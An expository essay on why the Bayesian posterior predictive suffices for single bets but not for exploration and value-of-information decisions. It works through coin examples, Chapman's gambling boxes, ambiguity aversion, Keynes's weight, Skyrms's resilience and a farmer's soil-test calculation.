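# Why the posterior predictive is not enough for exploration and value-of-information decisions

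## Hypotheses, predictions and why a single bet needs only the average

Bayesian decision theory is a mathematical account of how an agent should choose when it does not know how the world works. The agent, which may be a person, a firm or a computer program, lists the ways the world might work, assigns a probability to each, revises those probabilities as data arrive, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. Expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

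Such an agent can keep the list of rival accounts, with a probability on each, or average their forecasts into a single forecast of the next observation, called the posterior predictive. The single forecast is smaller and often easier to compute, and it is all the agent needs for one isolated bet. It is not enough when the agent must decide whether to run an experiment, try an unfamiliar option or ask a question, because two agents with the same forecast for the next observation can expect to learn very different things from that observation. The isolated bet comes first because the proof that the average suffices for it is short, and the average can fail when any of the proof's assumptions doesn't hold.

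### A coin and two hypotheses

A hypothesis is a complete account of how outcomes are generated, often written as a parameter value θ. Suppose a drawer holds equal numbers of fair coins and coins that land heads with probability 0.75, and an agent takes one without looking. The agent has two hypotheses, θ = 0.5 and θ = 0.75, where θ is the chance of heads. Before any toss, it gives each a probability of one half. These starting probabilities are its prior.

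The agent tosses the coin and sees heads. Bayes' rule tells it how to revise:

p(θ|D) = p(D|θ) p(θ) / Σ p(D|θ′) p(θ′)

Here D is the data so far, p(D|θ) is the probability of those data if θ is true, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the hypotheses, so that the new probabilities add up to one. The numerator is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the fair coin and 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 for the biased coin. Dividing each by their sum gives the posterior, which is 0.4 for the fair coin and 0.6 for the biased one. A tail would instead have given two thirds for the fair coin and one third for the biased one.

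To forecast the next toss, the agent averages the two hypotheses' forecasts with the posterior as weights:

p(y|D) = Σ p(y|θ) p(θ|D)

This is the one-step predictive, where y is the next outcome. Many papers call it the "posterior predictive" or "marginal prediction". For heads it is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.65. No coin in the drawer lands heads 65 per cent of the time; the figure summarises the agent's information about which coin it holds. An agent certain that its coin had θ = 0.65 would arrive at the same figure.

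The posterior describes uncertainty about inferred quantities such as θ, while the predictive describes uncertainty about future observations. People easily confuse the two. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) separates them and concentrates on the predictive, because we can compare a forecast with what then happens but can't observe the true parameter.

### Why good forecasters output the mixture

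The one-step predictive is also the best forecast under log loss, the most common way of scoring forecasts. Log loss is a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave heads a probability of 0.9 gets a small penalty if heads comes up and a large one if tails does.

Say the agent's overall probability of heads is p, and it announces q. Its expected log loss is

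−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives q = p, so the agent does best to announce its own averaged probability. After one head in the drawer example, announcing 0.65 gives an expected loss of 0.647 (with natural logarithms). Announcing 0.75, as the likelier hypothesis implies, gives 0.672, and announcing the fair coin's 0.5 gives 0.693. Forecasting as though the most probable hypothesis were true is therefore a mistake, though here it raises the expected loss by only 0.025.

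The same argument works for any number of outcomes. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, give the general theorem with a proof of a few lines: among all possible predictors, the one with the lowest expected log loss outputs the mixture of the hypotheses' forecasts, with posterior weights. The result is old. *Variational Prediction* (2023) credits Aitchison, writing in 1975, with showing that the posterior predictive is optimal by a closely related measure, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution. (That divergence is the extra log loss a forecaster pays for using the wrong distribution.)

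If the agent keeps updating and forecasting with the mixture over a long run, its total log loss exceeds that of the best hypothesis on its list by at most log(1/w), where w is that hypothesis's prior probability. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) proves this in one line. The mixture's probability for the whole run of data is a sum of positive terms, so it is at least as large as any one of them, and taking logarithms gives the bound. With the drawer of coins, not knowing which coin it holds adds at most log 2, about 0.69, to the agent's total log loss, however many times it tosses.

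A forecaster can even approximate the mixture without computing the posterior, p(θ|D). In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks with log loss to predict hidden labels in data sets simulated from a prior. They prove that this loss equals the expected divergence from the posterior predictive, up to a constant, so reducing it brings the network's forecasts closer to the mixture.

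### The single-bet result

A bet is an action a whose payoff depends on the next outcome y. Write u(a, y) for the utility. An agent that takes its hypotheses one at a time works out the expected utility of the bet under each, then averages over the posterior:

EU(a) = Σ_θ p(θ|D) Σ_y p(y|θ) u(a, y)

= Σ_y u(a, y) Σ_θ p(y|θ) p(θ|D)

= Σ_y u(a, y) p(y|D)

The step from the first line to the second only changes the order of the sums, which is valid because expected utility is linear in the probabilities and u(a, y) does not contain θ. The last line no longer contains the hypotheses, so two agents with the same utilities and the same predictive will give every such bet the same expected utility, however different their posteriors are. They need the whole predictive to rank all such bets, because if two agents give some outcome different probabilities, a bet on that outcome at odds between the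 two will appeal to only one of them.

Kyburg (2013), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, gives this argument in a dispute over whether agents need probabilities of probabilities at all. He considers a die that may be loaded in any of several ways, and an even-money bet that the tenth roll will be a two. The payoff depends only on that roll. The long-run frequency of twos matters only as a guide to it, so once the agent has averaged over the possible loadings, the bet requires nothing more. Kyburg concludes that second-order probabilities contribute nothing conceptually. He still keeps the hypotheses, since he proposes to replace the two levels with a single joint distribution over hypotheses and outcomes, which preserves all the information. He concedes that looking only at the separate marginal distributions may lose some of it.

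For example, an agent might be offered a bet on either of two coins. It knows that the first is fair. The second has the same face on both sides, and the agent thinks it equally likely to be two-headed or two-tailed. For either coin, the agent can spend 4 units on a ticket that pays 10 if the next toss lands heads. The fair coin's ticket has an expected gain of 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1. The trick coin's ticket gains 6 if the coin is two-headed and loses 4 if it is two-tailed, so its expected gain is 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1. An expected-utility maximiser should be willing to buy either ticket and should pay nothing to swap one for the other.

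Risk aversion does not change this. A risk-averse agent has a utility function u that flattens as wealth rises, so losing 4 lowers its utility more than gaining 4 raises it. Starting from wealth w, it values both tickets at 0.5 u(w + 6) + 0.5 u(w − 4). The proof needs utility to be linear in probability, but the agent can value money in any way. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, states more generally that for an agent that maximises average utility in a known environment, the conditional distribution of the state it is betting on is a sufficient statistic. The agent can discard the observations behind that distribution and decide just as well.

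### What the result assumes

Besides expected utility, the proof assumes that the payoff depends only on the outcome the agent has forecast, that the agent chooses only once, and that it does not later use what it learns from the outcome.

*Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities* (2019) distinguishes utilities over predictions, u(y, h), from utilities over the parameter itself, ũ(θ, h), where h is the decision. Any utility over predictions induces one over θ by averaging over y, which is why the derivation above could start from the hypotheses and end without them. But some utilities over θ can't be derived from a utility over predictions. For example, a ticket that pays 10 if the coin in hand has two different faces is worth 10 with the fair coin and nothing with the trick coin, and the forecast of one half for heads doesn't help price it.

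The one-step predictive can also fail in less obvious ways. Suppose a contract pays the agent 0.1 minus the squared error of its guess at the coin's long-run frequency of heads. The best guess is 0.5 for both coins. With the fair coin the error is zero, so the contract is worth 0.1. With the trick coin the true frequency is 0 or 1, so the squared error is 0.25 and the contract is worth −0.15. The agent should sign for the fair coin and refuse for the trick coin, although its best guess and its one-step predictive are the same for both. Scientists and engineers often face payoffs of this kind. For example, a regulator who approves a drug cares about its rate of side effects across a population, which the forecast for one patient does not determine.

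The other two conditions are that the payoff depends on only one toss and that the agent doesn't bet again after seeing the result. If a payoff depends on two tosses together, the averaged forecasts for the individual tosses no longer determine its value. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) shows the same failure in combinatorial and sequential problems. If the agent may bet again after seeing the first toss, the trick coin and the fair coin call for different plans. The quantity to average now contains either a product of probabilities under one hypothesis or a later choice that depends on the data, so the derivation fails because the agent can no longer sum over θ in advance for a single outcome.

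### The dissent: spread that matters even in one bet

Many people would not regard the two tickets as equal, and some decision theorists agree with them. In *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making* (1988, first published in 1982), Gärdenfors and Sahlin object that strict Bayesianism demands the same decision whenever the probabilities and utilities are the same. In their example, Miss Julie is invited to bet on three tennis matches. She knows the players in the first well and expects an even contest, so this match is like the fair coin. She knows nothing about the players in the second. In the third, which is like the trick coin, she has heard that one player is excellent and the other a beginner, but not which is which. She gives each player an even chance in all three matches, yet it seems reasonable for her to bet only on the match she understands.

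Their remedy is to describe her beliefs with a set of probability assignments, drop the ones that are too unreliable, and choose the action whose worst expected utility across the rest is highest. An agent following this rule buys the ticket on the fair coin, which has an expected gain of 1, but refuses the ticket on the trick coin, because it would certainly lose 4 if that coin had two tails.

Daniel Ellsberg had already shown in 1961 that such preferences can conflict with any single set of probabilities. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and many of them would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference requires p(red) > p(black). The second requires p(black) + p(yellow) > p(red) + p(yellow), which means p(black) > p(red). These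 requirements contradict each other, so no posterior over the possible urns, whatever its average, makes both choices maximise expected utility.

The most developed account of these choices keeps the Bayesian posterior but changes how the agent uses it. In *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) have the agent compute an action's expected utility under each hypothesis, apply an increasing function φ to each result, and then average over hypotheses. If φ is concave, like the square root, the agent dislikes variation in expected utility across hypotheses.

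Suppose that a bet gives utility 100 on heads and 0 on tails, and φ is the square root. The fair coin has one hypothesis, with expected utility 50, so the bet is worth 50. For the trick coin, the agent averages √100 and √0 to get 5, then squares the result to undo φ, so the bet is worth 25. The predictive probability of heads is one half in both cases, but the agent values the bet on the fair coin twice as highly. If φ is a straight line, the two values are equal and the agent maximises expected utility as usual. Van Oosten and Wang (2026) call this case ambiguity neutrality in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*.

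Van Oosten and Wang also show that the single-bet result can fail without aversion to ambiguity. Banks measure market risk by expected shortfall, the average loss over some worst fraction of outcomes, and this measure is not linear in probability. Suppose a contract loses 100 on tails and the shortfall is measured over the worst half of outcomes. For the fair coin, the shortfall is 100. For the trick coin, it is 0 if the coin is two-headed and 100 if it is two-tailed, which averages to 50, but it is 100 under the averaged forecast. The order of averaging therefore matters. An institution that averages the shortfalls across hypotheses will judge the trick coin safer than the fair one, which is the opposite of caution. Van Oosten and Wang prove that this happens in general as beliefs about the hypotheses spread out.

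All the ambiguity-averse models violate the sure-thing principle, one of the axioms from which Leonard Savage derived expected utility in 1954. Under this principle, if two actions have the same payoff in some event, the size of that shared payoff should not affect the choice between them. In Ellsberg's urn, adding a prize of 10 on yellow to both the red bet and the black bet reverses the preference. Ambiguity aversion is still a coherent position with serious defenders. In the working paper behind the smooth model, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002) call the normative case for such violations "debatable" but insist that many people would stand by their choices on reflection. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derive the smooth model from axioms weaker than Savage's, and Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, survey the wider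 family of theories for beliefs that no Bayesian prior can express.

It causes problems once information arrives between the plan and the choice. Suppose someone draws a ball, announces whether it is yellow, and then lets the agent switch colours. If the ball is not yellow, the agent must choose between 10 on red and 10 on black, whichever pair of bets it began with. If it now prefers red, it will abandon its plan to hold "black or yellow", and if it prefers black, it will abandon its plan to bet on red. It can keep both plans only if its choice depends on the prize for yellow, even though yellow has been ruled out. An agent that foresees breaking its own plan may even pay not to hear the announcement. Economists have found conditions under which an agent using the worst-case rule plans consistently, but these conditions hold fixed the timing and structure of the information, which an exploring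 agent chooses for itself.

For that reason, the agents in the rest of the discussion maximise expected utility. This assumption also makes it harder, and more interesting, to show that the average is not enough. An ambiguity-averse agent needs its separate hypotheses because it dislikes the spread between them. If an agent that doesn't mind the spread needs them too, the need must come from learning.

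### Two kinds of uncertainty

The trick coin's uncertainty is all epistemic, which means it is uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, and data can reduce it. The fair coin's uncertainty is all aleatoric, which means it is randomness that would remain even if the agent knew the true hypothesis. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (Mittal, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same pair of coins to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

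For numerical outcomes, such as a coin flip with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0, Haußmann and colleagues split the variance of the next outcome exactly into two terms. The aleatoric term is the variance within each hypothesis, averaged over the posterior. The epistemic term is the variance, over the posterior, of the hypotheses' mean forecasts.

| Coin | Chance of heads on the next toss | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total |
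|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Trick | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| From the drawer, after one head | 0.65 | 0.2125 | 0.015 | 0.2275 |

The one-step predictive determines the total uncertainty but not how much of it comes from noise and how much from what the agent could still learn. Mittal and colleagues illustrate this with a normal distribution. If the agent's uncertainty about a mean has variance σ² and each observation adds noise of variance τ², the forecast for the next observation has variance σ² + τ². An agent with σ² = 3 and τ² = 1 therefore issues the same forecast as one with σ² = 1 and τ² = 3 if their best guesses of the mean agree, even though the first agent has far more to learn about the mean.

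The split is relative to the agent's list of hypotheses. Haußmann and colleagues give the example of a die roll, which someone with enough microscopic detail could predict outright and which counts as random only in models that leave that detail out. The same goes for the fair coin. An agent that could film the toss and had hypotheses about spin and speed would move some of that 0.25 from the aleatoric column to the epistemic one. (Radioactive decay is another matter, since on standard quantum mechanics no richer list of hypotheses removes the randomness.)

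Whether or not the split is relative, it determines how the agent's forecast changes after a toss. Kyburg has doubts about second-order probabilities, but observes that they reflect an agent's willingness to change its first-order ones when new evidence comes in. After one toss of the trick coin, the agent knows how every later toss will land, whereas after one toss of the fair coin, its forecast is still one half.

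## Two gambling boxes with the same odds and different best plans

The agent learns everything about the trick coin from one toss, but so far it has had no chance to profit from what it learns. In *Probability, knowledge, and meta-probability*, David Chapman (2013) devised a gambling game that gives the agent that chance. He posted it on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, where readers solved the game and then argued about what it proved.

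The player sees three boxes, one brown and two green, with the green ones identical on the outside. Each box takes a one-dollar coin and spins a wheel with a hundred holes. The box returns two dollars if the wheel stops at an open hole and nothing if the hole is plugged. The brown box has 45 open holes, one green box has 90, and the other green box has none. The player inspects the wheels, then draws a closed box from a sack and receives 100 coins. They may insert as many coins as they like and keep the rest, along with anything the box pays out, but they can't gamble their winnings.

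Let θ be the share of open holes. A player who draws the brown box has one hypothesis, θ = 0.45. A player who draws a green box has two, θ = 0.9 and θ = 0, each with probability one half. The one-step predictive probability of a payout is 0.45 for either box, so the first coin returns 90 cents on average, a loss of 10 cents. A player with only one coin should therefore keep it with either box. A player with 100 coins should still not play the brown box, but should start playing the green one.

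### Solving the green box

Backward induction solves such games by starting from the last decisions. Once the player knows what each later position is worth, they can work out which earlier choice leads to the best ones.

After one payout, the player knows θ = 0.9, because the other green box never pays. Each further coin returns 1.80 dollars on average, a gain of 0.80, so the player should insert all the remaining coins.

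If the box has only failed so far, the player must weigh the chance that it is the good one. The good box fails one time in ten and the empty box fails every time, so each failure divides the odds on the good box by ten. The probability that the box is good falls from 1/2 to 1/11 after one failure, 1/101 after two, and 1/1001 after three.

| Failures so far | Probability of the good box | Chance that the next coin pays | Expected gain from inserting it and then playing well |
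|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 38.61 |
| 1 | 0.0909 | 0.0818 | 5.58 |
| 2 | 0.0099 | 0.0089 | −0.29 |
| 3 | 0.0010 | 0.0009 | −0.93 |

If the third coin pays after two failures, the player gains 1 dollar on it and expects to gain 0.80 on each of the other 97, for a total of 78.60. If it fails, the player loses 1 dollar. The probability that it pays is 0.0089, so the expected gain from playing it is 0.0089 × 78.60 − 0.9911, or about −0.29. Later attempts are worse, because the probability of the good box keeps falling and fewer coins remain to exploit it. The player should therefore stop after two failures, with an expected further gain of zero.

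After one failure, a payout would bring 1 + 0.8 × 98 = 79.40 dollars, so playing the second coin is worth 0.0818 × 79.40 − 0.9182 = 5.58. On the first coin, a payout brings 1 + 0.8 × 99 = 80.20, while a failure loses 1 dollar but leaves the option of playing the second coin, for a net value of 5.58 − 1 = 4.58. The whole game is therefore worth 0.45 × 80.20 + 0.55 × 4.58, or about 38.61 dollars. Even if the player were told at the start which green box they held, their expected gain would be only 40 dollars, since half the time they would keep their coins and half the time they would gain 80.

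Chapman left the stopping point as an exercise. A commenter under Chapman's post compared giving up after one, two and three failures and chose two, with about 138.6 coins at the end. Another gave a shorter argument for stopping after two failures. At that point, the box has a 1/101 probability of being good, in which case continuing could gain at most 98 dollars, and a 100/101 probability of being empty, in which case continuing would lose at least 1 dollar. Inserting a third coin is therefore not worthwhile under any plan, because the expected gain is at most 98/101 of a dollar and the expected loss is at least 100/101.

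The gain comes entirely from being able to stop, because a player who commits all 100 coins in advance expects to lose 10 dollars with either colour. The right stopping point also depends on the number of coins. It takes at least 2 coins to justify trying the green box once, 15 to justify a second try after a failure, and 141 to justify a third.

### The same reversal with two coins

Jeremy Salwen, another commenter, shrank the game to two coins so that he could write out the plans. His list omits the plan of inserting one coin and keeping the other regardless, which makes the comparison clearer. These are the amounts the player expects to hold at the end:

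| Plan | Green box | Brown box |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both coins | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Insert one, keep the other | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| Insert both | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Insert one, and the second only after a payout | 2.26 | 1.855 |
| Insert one, and the second only after a failure | 1.44 | 1.845 |

The first three plans ignore the result of the first coin, and they have the same value for both boxes. In the last two, the second decision depends on that result, and the values differ between the boxes. With the green box, inserting the first coin costs 10 cents on average, but it gives the player a 0.45 chance of finding the good box and gaining 80 cents on the second coin. That adds 0.36, which raises 1.90 to 2.26. With the brown box, a payout gives no information about the second coin, so inserting that coin loses the player another 10 cents on average.

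### What Salwen and Lee disagreed about

Chapman concluded that one probability can't capture everything a person knows about an uncertain event. Salwen thought Chapman was blaming probability for a mistake in the calculation. The standard method is to choose the plan with the highest expected utility. A player who refuses the green box because 90 cents is less than a dollar has left out the value of using the first result to decide about the second coin.

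He also argued that putting a distribution over the probability wouldn't correct this kind of mistake. In his example, a shop's managers know how many days an employee has worked since the last payday, but never remember when it was, so every day has a one-in-five chance of being payday. The employee earns 100 dollars a day, reasons that going in today is worth only 20 dollars, and stays at home. The same reasoning keeps the employee at home every day. Replacing 0.2 with a narrow bell curve around 0.2 doesn't change the decision, because the error is forgetting that a day's work counts towards the next payday, whenever it comes.

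Jonathan Lee replied that he had no objection to calculating expected utility over whole plans, but was asking what a player has to remember to do it. Someone who writes down 0.45 and forgets the colour of the box can't work out the new forecast after the first coin. Lee then changed the employment example so that 20 per cent of employers pay every day and 80 per cent never pay. The chance of being paid today is still 0.2, but an employee who isn't paid on the first day should not return.

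Chapman's third box, which is blue, is a less extreme example of the same problem. Its θ is a fixed value between 0 and 0.9, with every value in that range about equally likely.

| Box | Chance that the first coin pays | Chance for the second after a payout | Chance for the second after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Green | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Blue | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

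One payout from the blue box makes further gambling favourable but doesn't prove that the box is a good one, so the player should keep revising their estimate of its odds. Even the simple plan of inserting one coin, then the other 99 only if the first pays, has an expected gain of about 8.8 dollars. The best plan has a higher expected gain, but it can't exceed the 17.8 dollars that a player who could count the holes would expect.

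Salwen is right that ordinary probability and expected utility solve the puzzle, and Lee is right that the one-step predictive does not contain the probabilities Salwen's solution uses. Salwen's own figures show this. For the green box, he puts the chance that two coins both pay at 0.405, which is half of 0.9 × 0.9. That calculation requires the two hypotheses. He can't get the answer from 0.45 alone, because its square is 0.2025, the correct answer for the brown box. Both men accept that some set of probabilities is adequate, and Chapman agreed that the game has a standard solution. He had meant only that equal probabilities can call for different decisions.

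Listing a separate forecast for every future coin doesn't help either, as another commenter observed. Suppose one coin is fair and another has a chance of heads that is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Before any tosses, the forecast probability of heads on any single future toss is 1/2 for both coins. But the chance of two heads in a row is 1/4 for the fair coin and 1/3 for the other, because a first head raises the forecast for the second toss to 2/3. The difference appears only in the joint predictive distribution, which gives probabilities to whole sequences.

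A player could in principle store those probabilities without using hypotheses. However, 100 coins have about 10^30 possible sequences of results, and one commenter noted that this sort of calculation grows combinatorially with the length of the game. For the green box, the player can replace the list with two values of θ and a probability for each.

### Weight of evidence and resilience

Keynes distinguishes the probability of a conclusion from its weight in "The Weight of Arguments", a chapter of his 1921 *Treatise on Probability*. The probability depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, while the weight depends on how much relevant evidence there is. New relevant evidence may lower the probability, but it always increases the weight. For example, the probability of drawing a white ball from an urn may be one half because the urn is known to hold equal numbers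 of black and white balls, or because nobody knows the proportions. Keynes gives the first judgement more weight.

He wrote, "I remain uncertain as to how much importance to attach to it". He found it hard to think of a clear case in which weight should affect a decision, and he saw no obvious principle for how long to collect evidence before acting. Backward induction gives a stopping rule for the green box, where the player should give up after two failures with 100 coins and after three with 141.

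But weight doesn't quite measure what the player needs to know. Peden's *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's “Weight of Arguments”* defines it as the quantity of relevant evidence in an argument's premises. Suppose the player draws one of the three boxes in the dark. Each box has a probability of one third, and the forecast for the first coin is 0.45. Someone then tells the player that the box is green. This adds evidence, so the weight rises, but the forecast stays at 0.45. The player now has more reason to experiment, because the new evidence has ruled out the middle hypothesis and left the two extremes. In the dark, even a plan with perfect information would gain only 26.7 dollars on average, since just one box in three is worth playing. Once the player knows that the box is green, the game is worth 38.6 dollars.

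In *Resiliency, propensities, and causal necessity* (1977), the philosopher of science Brian Skyrms proposed a quantity closer to the one the player needs, the resilience of a probability. It is one minus the largest change that any of a chosen set of possible findings would make to the probability. If the set contains only the two results of the first coin, the forecast of 0.45 for a later coin has a resilience of 1 with the brown box, 0.85 with the blue and 0.55 with the green.

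According to *Credal resilience*, an online reference entry from Effective Altruism Concepts, new information is usually more valuable when credences (degrees of belief) have low resilience, because it is more likely to change them. But low resilience doesn't always make information valuable. If the green box returned one dollar instead of two, its forecast would be no more resilient than before, but even the good box would lose 10 cents per coin. The player would keep every coin whatever they learned, so the information would be worth nothing.

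### Jaynes's distribution over probabilities

Chapman borrowed his analysis from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Jaynes (2003), *The Ap distribution and rule of succession*, a chapter of the textbook *Probability Theory*, begins with a robot that reasons from everything it has ever learned. For each new problem, the robot must search its entire memory for relevant facts, which takes longer as it ages. People keep summaries of their past conclusions and forget many of the details, and Jaynes wanted a mechanism that would let the robot do the same.

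For a proposition A, such as "the next coin pays", he introduces a further proposition A_p for each number p between 0 and 1. A_p says that the probability of A is p, regardless of any other evidence E:

P(A | A_p, E) = p

The robot stores a distribution over these propositions and uses it to forecast and update, as the agent with the drawer of coins did with its posterior over θ. The distribution has a single spike at 0.45 for the brown box and two equal spikes, at 0 and 0.9, for the green box.

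Skyrms considers a related problem in *Three Ways to Give a Probability Assignment a Memory*. An agent that updates its probabilities and discards the evidence can't later retract an observation it finds was mistaken. It could keep a diary of its original prior and everything it has observed, but the diary would grow very long over time. Skyrms notes that for tosses of a coin with unknown bias, it is enough to record the number of tosses and the number of heads.

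If the prior is a beta distribution, with density proportional to θ^(α−1)(1 − θ)^(β−1), the diary needs only two numbers, α and β. Each head adds 1 to α, each tail adds 1 to β, and the forecast for heads is α/(α + β). An agent with α = 4, β = 2 and an agent with α = 400, β = 200 both forecast heads with probability 2/3. After one more head, the first agent's forecast rises to 0.714 and the second's to 0.667. Either agent can undo the update by subtracting 1 from α. An agent that had stored only 2/3 could not make or undo the update.

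Several commenters under Chapman's post objected that A_p adds nothing new, because statisticians already treat θ as an unknown parameter and put an ordinary probability distribution over it. This objection is correct for the boxes, where p is the share of open holes and a "probability of a probability" is just a probability about how many plugs someone put in a wheel. One commenter preferred to talk about rival models of the box, because talk of probabilities of probabilities soon confuses people.

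Jaynes also uses the notation more ambitiously, for the proposition that there was once life on Mars, where nothing corresponds to the wheel. A wide distribution over p can express that the robot's opinion is unstable, but it doesn't determine how the robot should respond to a soil test. The robot also needs the probability of the test result if Mars once had life and its probability if it did not.

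The same limitation affects the boxes if evidence can come from elsewhere. A player who keeps the A_p distribution can forget the colour of the box and the set-up of the experiment, as Lee claimed, if all further evidence comes from putting coins in the same box. But suppose a friend draws the other green box and it pays out. The sack held only one good green box, so the player now knows that their own is empty and should stop. If a separate coin toss had instead decided whether each green box was good or empty, the player would have started with the same two spikes but learned nothing about their own box from the friend's success. A player who remembered only the spikes would not know which situation they were in, or whether to insert another coin.

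## How the value of an experiment is calculated before it is run

The player with the green box learned by gambling, but agents can often gather information before they commit to anything. A company can run a trial, a doctor can order a scan, and a program can ask its user a question. To decide whether the information is worth gathering, the agent must value it before knowing the result. Statisticians call this calculation preposterior analysis, because it works through the posteriors the agent might end up with. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) set out to make utility and subjective probability usable in the economics of sampling. Ronald Howard's 1966 paper "Information Value Theory" applied the same reasoning to problems such as a construction company's bid for a contract.

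### A soil test

Suppose a farmer can plant a new crop that gains 100 if it succeeds and loses 80 if it fails, in thousands of dollars. The crop succeeds on well-drained soil and fails on any other, and the farmer thinks the field has a 0.4 probability of draining well. Planting now has an expected value of 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 80 = −8. Leaving the field empty is worth 0, so that is the best choice without more information. (The farmer maximises expected money, which keeps the arithmetic simple.)

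A laboratory sells a drainage test that comes back positive for 80 per cent of well-drained fields and negative for 80 per cent of the rest. To value the test, the farmer first works out how likely each result is. The probability of a positive result is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44, which leaves 0.56 for a negative one. The farmer then uses Bayes' rule to find the probability of good drainage after each result, and chooses the best action given that probability.

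| Result | Probability of the result | Chance that the crop succeeds | Expected gain from planting | Best choice | Value of that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.44 | 0.727 | 50.9 | Plant | 50.9 |
| Negative | 0.56 | 0.143 | −54.3 | Leave empty | 0 |

The average of the last column, weighted by the probability of each result, is 0.44 × 50.9 + 0.56 × 0 = 22.4. Acting now is worth 0, so the expected value of sample information is 22.4 − 0 = 22.4. The farmer should buy the test at any price below that.

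A perfect test would be worth more. It would come back positive with probability 0.4, and the farmer would then plant and gain 100. Otherwise, the farmer would leave the field empty. The expected value of perfect information is therefore 0.4 × 100 − 0 = 40. No test can be worth more than that, so one that costs 45 is not worth buying, however accurate it is.

### The step that needs more than a forecast

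Now suppose the crop grows equally well on any soil but needs a wet summer, which has a probability of 0.4 whatever the soil is like. The forecast for the harvest is still a 0.4 chance of gaining 100 and a 0.6 chance of losing 80. The field still has a 0.4 probability of draining well, so the laboratory's test still comes back positive with probability 0.44. But the crop's chance of success is 0.4 whether the result is positive or negative, so the farmer leaves the field empty in both cases and the test is worth 0.

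The two cases differ only at the step where the farmer updates the forecast for the harvest. The one-step predictive for the harvest is enough to calculate the value of acting now and the value of knowing the harvest in advance. The latter is 40 in both cases, because a farmer who knew the harvest would plant only when the crop was going to succeed. But the predictive doesn't give the probability of success after a positive test, which is 0.727 when the soil determines the outcome and 0.4 when the weather does. Adding a separate forecast for the test result doesn't help, since that forecast is also the same in both cases. The farmer needs the joint distribution of the test result and the harvest. The probability of both a positive test and a successful crop is 0.32 in the soil case and 0.176 in the weather case.

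As with the gambling boxes, the farmer cannot use a record of how one source of evidence would change the forecast to value another source, such as a satellite photograph of the field. The farmer needs the hypotheses about the soil to value the photograph.

*A Note on Information Value Theory for Experiments Defined in Extensive Form* (Ponssard, 1974) defines an experiment as a random variable whose possible values are posterior distributions. The soil test has a 44 per cent chance of moving the farmer's forecast to 0.727 and a 56 per cent chance of moving it to 0.143. Weighted by their chances, these average to 0.4, the farmer's current forecast. The same is true of every experiment, because an agent that expected its forecast to rise on average should have raised it already. Many different experiments therefore have the same average. For example, when the weather decides the harvest, the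 test has a 100 per cent chance of leaving the forecast at 0.4.

### Why free information never has negative expected value

The value of the soil test can fall to zero, but it can't fall below. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an expected-utility maximiser never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before it acts. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives the proof in a few lines. Let e be a possible result and u(a, θ) the expected utility of act a if hypothesis θ is true. An agent that acts now gets

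max_a Σ_θ p(θ) u(a, θ) = max_a Σ_e Σ_θ p(e|θ) p(θ) u(a, θ)

The sum over e on the right changes nothing, because the probabilities p(e|θ) add up to one for each θ. An agent that waits for the result expects to get

Σ_e p(e) max_a Σ_θ p(θ|e) u(a, θ) = Σ_e max_a Σ_θ p(e|θ) p(θ) u(a, θ)

This step uses Bayes' rule to replace p(e) p(θ|e) with p(e|θ) p(θ). The two right-hand sides differ only in whether the agent chooses the act a once for all results or separately for each result. An agent that may choose separately can still choose the same act every time, so it can't expect to do worse, and it expects to do strictly better unless some single act is at least as good as every alternative after every possible result.

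Ramsey gave a version of the theorem in the 1920s in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a short note published long after his death. Janina Hosiasson came close to the same argument in a neglected 1931 article, which Torsell (2024) discusses in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*.

Ramsey considers an unknown proposition with probability p and writes φ(p) for the agent's expected gain from acting as well as it can at that probability. He shows that φ curves upwards. An experiment moves the agent from p to one of two new probabilities, r or s, whose average, weighted by how likely each is, equals p. Because φ curves upwards, the straight line joining the points on the curve at r and s lies above the curve at p. The height of this gap at p is the expected gain from the experiment.

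For the farmer whose harvest depends on the soil, φ(p) is the larger of 0 and 180p − 80. It stays at 0 until p reaches 0.444, where planting becomes worthwhile, then rises linearly. The soil test is valuable because its two possible results move the farmer's probability to opposite sides of 0.444. If the test were only 54 per cent accurate, a positive result would raise the probability to just 0.439. The farmer would not plant after either result, so the test would be worth nothing. Ramsey reached the stronger conclusion that any relevant evidence has positive value, because he assumed that the agent can adjust its actions by small amounts. A farmer who could adjust the seed and fertiliser to suit each probability would gain a little even from the weak test.

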